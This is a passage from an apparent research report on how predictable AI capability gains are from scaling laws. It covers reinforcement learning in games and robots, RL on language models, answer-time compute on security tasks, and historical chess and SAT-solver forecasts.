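The league contained only the team's own agents and the random player, so a rating of 2,186 in Craftax shows that an agent is much better than random play and somewhat better than the team's agents trained with less compute. It doesn't show whether the agent can finish the game or whether a person would beat it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have no direct meaning in terms of the task, and that they may be less informative where the size of the reward matters.

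Ignoring the size of the reward removes the unevenness, but it also hides how much better one agent is than another. If one agent gets 30 points on every level, an agent that gets 31 and an agent that gets 60 would both win every comparison with it, so those results alone couldn't show which improvement was larger. If the points stood for money stolen or machines damaged, that difference would be the main thing people wanted to know.

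To use such a law as a warning, someone has to find where the ability in question lies on the rating scale. This is feasible for human-level play, since people could play the same 1,024 versions and get a rating, and the law would then estimate the compute an agent needs to match them. But if no person or program has yet shown an ability, there is no player to rate. Converting the forecast rating back into a return does not help either, because points do not rise evenly with skill.

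### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

The larger of two Craftax networks did better than the smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again by 10^15. Zheng and colleagues connect this reversal to ray interference, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) named in *Ray Interference*. It can arise when an agent learns several skills with one network, progress on one skill undoes progress on another, and the agent learns only from what it can already do.

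In their simplest example, an agent has to learn the right action in each of two situations. Let J₁ and J₂ be its chances of choosing correctly. With trial-and-error learning, J₁ changes at the rate

2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from practice in the first situation. The second is the damage from learning in the other situation, because the two share a parameter. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, the rates are about −0.006 and +0.10, so the stronger skill improves while the weaker one gets worse. When J₂ is close to 1, the damage nearly stops, but by then the agent so rarely succeeds at the weaker skill that it has little to learn from. At J₁ = 0.05, the skill improves about 28 times more slowly than at 0.5. Total performance stays almost flat for a long time and then rises again.

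In the same example, the plateau disappears if a teacher supplies the right answers, because the agent no longer has to succeed by chance before it can learn. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like a staircase, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Unlike the jumps in language models that came from harsh scoring, these plateaus would not show progress under a smoother metric, because the weaker skill really does get worse for a while. A forecaster could easily mistake such a plateau for the limit of the method. But Schaul and colleagues stress that many deep RL systems show no plateaus, even on complex tasks.

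In Craftax, the conflict is between fighting and exploring. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. The first level's door is always open, but it is inside a mountain. Fighting is easier to learn than reaching that door, so agents learn it first. At about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, they learn to enter the dungeon and stop fighting on the way, because those battles are optional, even though they bring rewards. The agent replaces one skill with another, so it doesn't need more capacity, and a smaller network can train on more gameplay with the same compute.

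Zheng and colleagues offer this account as a conjecture, supported by the agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon. A reversal between two network sizes differs somewhat from the plateau in the simple example. Schaul and colleagues suggest stronger checks, such as seeing whether the effect goes away when researchers train a separate network for each skill or keep the training data fixed.

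Because of the Craftax reversal, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. Whether progress is regular seems to depend on how a game's rules and rewards interact with learning, so regular progress in one game doesn't guarantee it in the next. The evidence is only one stretch of training in one game, below the range in which they fitted their law for Elo. But a forecaster who had stopped at 3 × 10^14 FLOP would have concluded that extra compute favours smaller networks. Someone who saw only the smooth line above 10^15 FLOP could not have inferred the earlier reversal, and could not rule out another at higher compute.

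### Predicting the data an agent needs

Many algorithms for controlling robots are value-based, which means that they learn to estimate the return that will follow each possible action. They can learn from the same experience many times, so a developer can save data by spending more compute. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange on 12 simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. They chose a target return and fitted the amount of data D needed to reach it as

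D = D_min + (b/σ)^a

where σ is the number of updates to the network per new piece of data, and D_min is the data needed however often the agent reuses it. By their constants for one group of tasks, going from one update to eight cuts the data needed by about 55% and raises the compute by about 80%.

They fitted the formula to data from these tasks with one to eight updates, then tested it at half an update and at 16, only a factor of two beyond the data at either end. They also held back results for returns of 700 and 800, on a scale where 1,000 is the best possible, and predicted how to divide a larger budget between data and compute. The forecasts looked good, but the team left tests over several orders of magnitude of compute to later work.

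In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added a term for network size, (c/N)^d, to the formula. On four tasks, it predicted the data needed with an average error of 10.0% for the settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings in between, and 18.0% when they doubled the largest update ratio or network width.

Neither project predicts the return itself. Fu and colleagues say a general law for return is impossible because return can be arbitrary and uneven. To fit the formula for a target return, researchers need runs that have already reached it. They can then estimate how much data a different setting would need to reach the same target. They can also estimate how best to use a larger budget, and they expect the return to rise, but the formulas, like intrinsic performance, don't give the new return.

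### Imitating an expert in NetHack

Return can scale smoothly when an agent learns by copying an expert. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the difficult dungeon game NetHack. The networks learned from recorded games to predict the program's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token, so the researchers could measure both cross-entropy loss and game score.

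Both followed laws in compute. The best score at each budget fitted

score = 1 / (a·C^(−k) + b)

which levels off at 1/b. Score also rose smoothly as loss fell, both in NetHack and in eight simpler Atari games, each with its own expert. This is a closer link than most language-model benchmarks have shown. The researchers chose games that give rewards frequently, and don't expect every game score to behave so well.

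They fitted the laws on runs of up to 5 × 10^18 FLOP and then trained three larger agents, one to test the forecast of loss and two to test the forecasts of score. The first used about 7 times as much compute as the largest fitted run, by the 6ND rule, and its loss matched the forecast almost perfectly. The other two went only about 1.5 and 3 times beyond the fitted range. Both scored slightly better than predicted, perhaps because they used a different learning-rate schedule. These are real forecasts of a score, but they extrapolate much less far than the tests in Craftax.

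The best agent scored 7,784 with one of the game's characters, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recorded games. AutoAscend averaged 17,274 in the recordings, and the fitted law levels off well below that. One possible reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of events from much earlier in the game. The networks predicted its actions better when given up to about 4,000 past steps, and also when given the character's inventory, which earlier projects had often left out. A forecast based on networks without that information might therefore have put the ceiling too low.

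In the Atari games, the scaling curves levelled off at the expert's score. Forecasters can therefore estimate roughly where progress from imitation will stop, which they can't do for trial-and-error learning. The limit depends on the expert. Human NetHack players average about 127,000 points, so imitating a better expert could raise the limit there considerably.

### Robots

Much of the recent work on robots also relies on imitation, and its clearest laws are for loss. *EgoScale* (February 2026) trained models on first-person videos of people using their hands. Validation loss, the loss on data held back from training, fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). The loss also strongly predicted how well real robots performed.

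*IronMind* (2026) found a similar line for a humanoid robot between 250 and 10,000 hours of pretraining data, with no sign of levelling off. In tests of planned movements, the model's progress towards its target rose from 14.7% to 44.9%. These lines describe finished runs, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast of a new run would be. The straight lines must also bend eventually, or they would reach a loss of zero. *Mind to Hand* (2025) comes closer to a forecast, because the losses that a scaling law predicted for a robot model closely matched the losses observed.

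*The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that on three simulated tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole, the failure rate fell as a power law in the amount of data. The logarithm of the amount of data needed was a linear function of 1/(P − c), where P measures the precision required and c is a constant for the task. When P is close to c, a small change in the precision required can therefore multiply the data needed many times over. Someone who extrapolated from an easier version of a task could badly underestimate the data needed for a version that requires only slightly more precision.

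*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis of 327 papers, which found that robot performance usually improves as a power law with data, parameters or compute, and improves faster than performance on language tasks. In driving, both loss and performance in simulated traffic improved as compute grew. But the survey finds few controlled studies and no reliable link yet between loss and success when a robot has to react to the results of its own actions. *EgoScale*'s link between loss and performance holds for one training recipe, so another laboratory can't assume that the same loss will produce the same level of skill on its own robots.

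Small models can also mislead forecasters about robots. Generalist AI pretrained models on more than 270,000 hours of data from robots and people handling real objects, according to *Physical AI*. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the company added data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Someone who could train only the smaller models would have concluded that more data no longer helped.

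## How predictable is reinforcement learning on language models?

Reinforcement learning on language models is predictable over short ranges. The first half of a stable training run predicts the second half well, at least on problems like those the model trains on. Published tests of this kind mostly extrapolate by a factor of two to four, compared with about 300 for Delphi's pretraining loss and 10,000 for GPT-4's.

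The gap matters because the pretraining laws don't cover RL after pretraining, which has produced much of the progress in reasoning and multi-step tasks since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which left plenty of room for growth.

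### How the training works

The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. In the experiments by Khatri's team, the model writes 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem, and less likely if it is below.

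If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right answer counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, every answer earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

### A curve with a ceiling

The usual measure of progress is the pass rate. It can't exceed 1, so Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that levels off:

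R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve.

In the team's longest run, the steepness B was 1.70. At that value, a model makes 2% of its total gain by the time compute reaches a tenth of C_mid, and 98% by ten times C_mid. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes only about 13 times the compute, which would cut a pretraining loss by less than 5%.

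The team tested the curve mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 maths problems held back from the training set. In one series of runs, they fitted it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 16,000. In the longest run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 and extrapolated to 100,000. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Each time, the results closely followed the predicted curve.

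These forecasts are less useful as warnings than pretraining forecasts. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that the method predicts the last part of a run from its early part, for a given starting model, which is very different from a pretraining law. The developer must already have the pretrained model and have done a large share of the RL before making a forecast. On the 80 chips Khatri's team used, a forecast made at 8,000 GPU-hours comes 100 hours, or about four days, before the run reaches 16,000.

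A forecast made late in training can also be easy, because predicting no change would be almost as accurate. With a steepness of 1.7, a model at five times C_mid has made 94% of its total gain, and doubling the compute only raises that to 98%.

The curve also holds only if training stays stable. The team's original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers became so long that training cut off more than 10% of them. The formula has no term for such a failure. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls large-scale RL "notoriously prone to instability", although it reports smooth gains for Meta's model, including on tasks not in the training data.

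### What moves the ceiling

Some choices in the training recipe change the ceiling, the level where the curve flattens, while others mainly change how quickly the curve gets there. One seemingly minor change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduced a mismatch between the chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model, which run different software and so calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token.

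The formula that turns rewards into updates also greatly affected the ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a recipe that looks worse in a short test can do better in a long one. A method that keeps chips from sitting idle mostly sped up training.

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. In the combined recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped Scout.

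A fitted ceiling is therefore the limit of one recipe on one model, not of RL in general. Scout matched the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling.

### Why the ceiling is hidden early on

When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

The early results then depend on A and C_mid only through the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can produce almost the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. The table shows two hypothetical runs, both with a starting pass rate of 20% and a steepness of 1.7. The first has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 15,000 GPU-hours.

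| RL compute in GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 50% | Pass rate with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| 4,000 | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| 100,000 | 49.4% | 77.7% |

The runs differ by only half a percentage point at 4,000 GPU-hours, a gap that the noise in an RL run can easily hide, but they end 28 points apart.

Data from the middle of the curve doesn't determine the ceiling, A, either. The slope at the midpoint is B(A − R₀)/4 per unit of ln C, so a nearly straight stretch of data fixes only the product of the steepness, B, and the total gain, A − R₀. The ceiling can be measured once the curve starts to flatten.

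Fitting a different formula to the same data can also change the forecast. Khatri's team fitted a power law with a ceiling to the longest run. Using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65.

Many RL runs end before they bend, so some later papers leave out the ceiling and fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

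R = R_ref + b·log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount of compute, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds b to it. This line approximates the middle of a sigmoid well, but it must eventually fail because it rises past 100%.

### How far the curves extrapolate

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on maths and another on maths and code, fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice as much compute as the first 200 steps alone. Over those first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and both had an average R² above 0.99.

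The maths run then stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, so the sigmoid predicted it better, and the straight line overestimated its performance by a growing margin. A forecaster could not have known which formula to use from how well each one fit at step 200.

The forecasts for maths and for the average over all benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the compute. Those for coding and planning were less steady, even though one of the runs included coding problems. This test was harder than the one by Khatri's team because it included benchmarks unlike the training problems.

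Cheng and colleagues also suggest why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, RL makes valid reasoning strategies more likely and invalid ones less likely. Both formulas approximate this process while the probability of picking a valid strategy stays within a limited range. The bound on their error grows with the square of the range's width and stays below 1% for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide. An excellent fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence that either formula holds beyond it.

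The table compares these tests with the pretraining forecasts.

| Forecast | Compute, relative to the most used in the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pretraining loss | at least 10,000 times | "high accuracy", with no error figure |
| Delphi, pretraining loss | about 300 times | off by 0.2% |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 2 times | close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 2.8 times | close match |
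| Cheng and colleagues | nearly 2 times | reliable in maths, less steady in coding and planning |

RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast that holds for a doubling of compute covers less than a third of an increase that size.

Forecasting across model sizes would give earlier notice. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths. The share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent that depended on model size N:

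k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Larger models learned faster, but the advantage levelled off towards K_max. Constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. This prediction is closer to a pretraining forecast because the fit used no results from the 72-billion model. However, that model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

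Tan and colleagues found steady improvement on maths tests outside the training set, from school problems to competitions. Code and science scores barely rose, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng's team trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, the models' scores on other tasks often moved in opposite directions. A developer who can forecast maths scores very accurately may therefore know almost nothing about how the same run will change an ability that nobody is training or measuring.

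### What pretraining loss predicts about RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining and RL together. They used chess because varying both stages is very expensive with ordinary language models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, written out as tokens. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was right.

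Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after RL rose in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Pretraining loss predicted performance after a lot of RL better than performance just before RL.

The researchers combined this result with the straight-line law:

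R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The curve f gives the score at the reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The gain rose mainly with the number of pretraining tokens and slightly with model size. More pretraining also gave the models a higher score at a given amount of RL.

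A developer can estimate L with a pretraining law like Hoffmann's, then use this formula to score a training plan before carrying it out. According to the formula, the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, using 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, each trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. This is useful support, but it covers only one model size.

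This restores part of the older warning. If the recipes for pretraining and RL stay fixed, a developer can predict loss from planned compute, then use that loss to estimate performance after RL. The estimate is much less certain than the loss forecast. The rank correlation of 0.99 measures how well loss orders the models, not how many points a forecast will miss by. The curve f is also fitted to models that have already been through RL, and a frontier model's loss is lower than any of theirs, so the forecast has to extrapolate.

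Task difficulty also limits the method. The researchers fitted the law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because strong models scored close to the maximum on easy puzzles and no model solved the hardest ones often. OpenAI had the same trouble with the 15 hardest programming problems when it forecast GPT-4's scores.

Changing the RL recipe can also make pretraining loss a worse predictor of performance after RL. The precision fix by Khatri's team raised the fitted ceiling by nine percentage points on the same pretrained model. Pretraining loss was unchanged, so no law based on it could have predicted the increase.

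### Agents that use tools

For agents, the choice of training data can matter as much as the amount of compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways to get more data: more environments (the tools and rules an agent works with), more tasks, or more attempts at the same tasks. It measures performance as −ln of the success rate and fits a power law with a floor to each. In maths with a Python tool, doubling the number of environments cut the part of this measure above the floor by about 25%, compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts.

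They then fitted a rule for dividing the compute budget to runs with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest budget in the fit. The rule predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. When the same compute was spent mostly on repeated attempts, the model reached only 42.9%. A forecaster who knew the total compute but not how it was divided could easily have been off by about eight points.

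The test used maths problems, so it doesn't show that forecasts work for projects lasting hours or days. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks closer to ordinary computer work. Agents had to find the right tools in simulated apps, such as a shop or a music service, and change the right records over several steps. The researchers fitted a law to models of four sizes and tested it on runs with up to 16 times the largest compute in the fit. Its average error was 0.0285 on a normalized score. A law based only on the number of tasks, without accounting for how varied the apps and their data were, had an error of 0.17.

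This is a longer extrapolation than the RL tests, but the agents did not learn by RL. Szot and colleagues found RL too expensive to run for all 849 models, so they trained the models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. As with the NetHack agents, performance was easier to forecast with imitation than with RL.

### Compute spent at answering time

A trained model can do more if its user lets it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that on computer security tasks, each doubling of the number of tokens an agent may use adds roughly the same number of percentage points to its success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved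 performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests an explanation for such lines. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task grew as a power law of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task would then need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The post's rough examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, imply a steeper rise, so the exponent is best treated as provisional.

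Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks lasting one to ten minutes, ten to a hundred minutes, and so on. If the length of task an agent can complete follows a power law in tokens, each tenfold increase in tokens lets it complete the same number of extra tasks, and its success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers chose, and could change on a different benchmark even if the agent stayed the same.

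The line also doesn't appear on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger compute budgets helped a great deal in security, advanced maths and work at a computer terminal, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

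Other studies found diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and rated the results in Elo. The agents kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the US research institute MIRI, reports a plateau for models from every release period it examined. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a correct answer when they reason for longer.

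The token budget used in testing can matter as much to capability forecasts as the choice of model. On AISI's security tasks, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Extending the trend from tests at the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current level and the rate of progress.

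AISI lists as an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones, and it is developing methods for making such predictions. Until those methods work, testers have to pay for the expensive runs. Those runs can still give some advance notice, because an ability that takes 100 million tokens today will become affordable to many more people if the price of tokens keeps falling.

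## Did hand-written programs improve predictably, and was AlphaGo foreseeable?

Hand-written chess programs improved so regularly that a 1986 forecast based only on their past ratings came within three years of the date when a computer beat the world champion. A 2011 forecast for Go was off by one year, but the program that fulfilled it, AlphaGo, used a method the forecast didn't cover.

People supply most of the knowledge in a hand-written program, so there is little or no training compute to plot. The most important resource is speed, meaning how many positions the program can examine before it has to move.

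### How speed becomes playing strength

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) describe how this works in Deep Thought, the chess computer they built as graduate students and the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue. The program lists every move it could play, every reply to each, and so on. One move by one side is called a ply. When the program reaches its depth limit, it scores each final position with an evaluation function, which adds up points for features such as the pieces each side has left and control of the centre. It then works backwards to find its best move, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself.

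A typical chess position has 38 possible moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 38. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning reduces that multiplier to about six. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already found, it skips the remaining replies to that move. Searching eight plies ahead then means examining about 1.7 million positions instead of 4 trillion.

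Greater depth helps because the evaluation function scores a position without playing out the moves that follow. If the search stops just after the program has won a knight for a pawn, for example, the program will play for that gain even when the opponent can win the knight back on the next move. Deep Thought reduced such errors by searching further wherever one side had only one good reply.

In the 1970s, programmers noticed that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If each ply takes six times as much work, a program's rating R at speed S is

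R = R₀ + 200·log₆(S/S₀)

where R₀ is its rating at speed S₀. Doubling the speed buys 0.39 of a ply, or 77 points, and a tenfold increase buys 257 points. As with AlphaZero, a straight line in Elo means that playing strength is a power law in compute, but here the program uses the compute during play rather than during training.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

Around 1980, Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved the play of Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories. He played 20-game matches between copies of Belle that searched to different depths. The copy that looked three plies ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against the one that looked four ahead, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo. In the next match, four plies against five, the gap was about 170. Both figures are rough because the matches were short. In a larger experiment with depths of four to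 nine plies, he found that the gain per ply shrank once ratings passed about 2,000.

Chess programmers remembered a gain of 100 rating points per doubling of speed, a figure that jack512 dates to 1982 in *Computer Chess Strength*. In the same discussion, a programmer replied that an extra ply was now worth more like 50 points, because modern programs search more selectively and a ply no longer means the same thing.

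*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022; a different Thompson) compared different programs instead of copies of one program. It fitted a straight line to the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and the line rises by 242 Elo for every tenfold increase in computing power. The paper also quotes the figure that Deep Blue's developers used to plan their hardware.

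| Estimate | Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Thompson, around 1980 | 100 | 332 |
| Hsu and colleagues, from 200 points per ply | 77 | 257 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 31 programs | 73 | 242 |
| Deep Blue's developers, for planning | 60 | 200 |

The estimates are fairly close, but any single program gains less from each doubling as its search grows. In tests of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Someone who had stopped measuring at 32,000 positions and assumed that every further doubling would add 208 points, as the last one had, would have overestimated the program's strength at 4 million by more than 560 points.

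The curve of rating against speed also varies between programs. Hans Berliner compared his chess machine Hitech with Lotech, a version from which he had removed most of the chess knowledge. According to a post in Uski's newsgroup thread, the two had drastically different curves, and neither matched Belle's.

The line across 60 years of programs stayed fairly straight, probably because programmers kept replacing old programs with better ones before the old curves flattened. If so, the 242 points are not the effect of computing power alone. Thompson and colleagues report that variation in computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. But computers and algorithms improved at the same time, so a fitted line can't separate their effects.

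A test with old hardware suggests that software mattered a great deal. Thompson and colleagues note that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The program, Stockfish 8, examined about 6,200 positions per second on a 1995 home computer, while Deep Blue examined 200 million per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. A forecaster who knew only Deep Blue's speed would have overestimated, by a factor of tens of thousands, the speed that a better program would need.

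The best chess program's rating also rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate and found none. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years. That year the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also jumped without changing their hardware, so the faster computer and the new program probably both contributed.

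### Was Deep Blue's victory forecast?

Several people forecast Deep Blue's victory from trends, but their dates were a few years too early. In 1986, David Levy, a chess master who had bet against the machines, extrapolated from the 1967–1985 ratings of chess programs and predicted that a computer would reach world-champion level in 1994 (discussed in Phelps and Whitley, 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*).

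Hsu's team instead predicted playing strength from search speed. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a rating of about 2,600. The team planned a machine that would examine a billion per second, and calculated that it would play at about 3,400, or 500 points above Kasparov, if the relation between speed and strength held. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992.

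| Forecast | Basis | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | recent progress in AI research | by 1968 |
| Levy, 1986 | ratings of past programs | 1994 |
| 43 experts and strong players, 1989 | judgement | median about 2000, mean 2005 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | speed of a planned machine | perhaps 1992 |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | weaknesses of current programs | 2010–2020 |
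| Actual result | | 1997 |

Simon and Newell's forecast, reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was the least accurate, and they made it before there were enough ratings to extrapolate. In 1984, a panel of experts still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

The median expert in the 1989 survey and Levy's trend were each off by three years, in opposite directions. For a warning, it's usually better to err early. Levy himself answered 2014 in that survey, so he did not fully trust his own trend.

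Hyatt, a chess programmer, had answered 2000 in the survey but later became more pessimistic. His program could not distinguish isolated passed pawns (those with no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns in their way) that would win the game from those that would become a burden. He thought this would require far better chess knowledge, and that Kasparov could survive the tactics until programs had it. He was probably right about the pawns, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without the general breakthrough in knowledge that Hyatt thought necessary. Kasparov made a similar mistake in January 1988, when he ruled out a computer beating a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat Grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

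The forecast by Hsu's team went wrong mainly because the machine was late and slower than planned. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan asked in 1996 why the prediction had not come true. The project's manager said the work had taken longer than expected, and his colleague Murray Campbell pointed out that they had made the prediction conditional on present trends. Deep Blue had just lost a match to Kasparov by 4 games to 2, searching about 100 million positions per second. The version that beat him by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997 searched 200 million per second, a fifth of the planned speed.

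The relation between speed and strength also overestimated Deep Blue. By the rule of 200 points per ply, it should have been about 250 points stronger than Kasparov in 1996 and over 300 points stronger in 1997. Its match scores correspond to being 120 points weaker in 1996 and 60 points stronger in 1997. Six games are too few to measure a rating well, but the shortfall is consistent with the flattening curves for Belle and Houdini.

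Ken Thompson may have made the best forecast from search depth. In 2005, he recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that programs would reach world-class play at a depth of 12 or 13 plies. In 1996, Deep Blue searched every line to 12 plies and some much further. Thompson's account is a recollection, so it's weaker evidence than a forecast published at the time.

After the match, Levy (1997) compared the old predictions with extrapolations from speed and from ratings over time. He concluded that Deep Blue was one of the four best players in the world, but not that it was clearly better than Kasparov. A rating trend can predict the year when a program becomes a serious challenger, but chance and preparation affect which match it wins.

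### Hardware and algorithms in SAT solvers

Hand-written programs for weather forecasting, which solve equations of physics, also improved steadily with computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit for every tenfold increase in computing power. As in chess, though, it's hard to separate the effects of better hardware and better software after the fact.

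Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated them by experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. For example, "A or B, and not A" is true when A is false and B is true, but no choice of values makes "A, and not A" true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so solvers need ways to avoid trying them all.

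The researchers ran six solvers, three dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by the three solvers in each group.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

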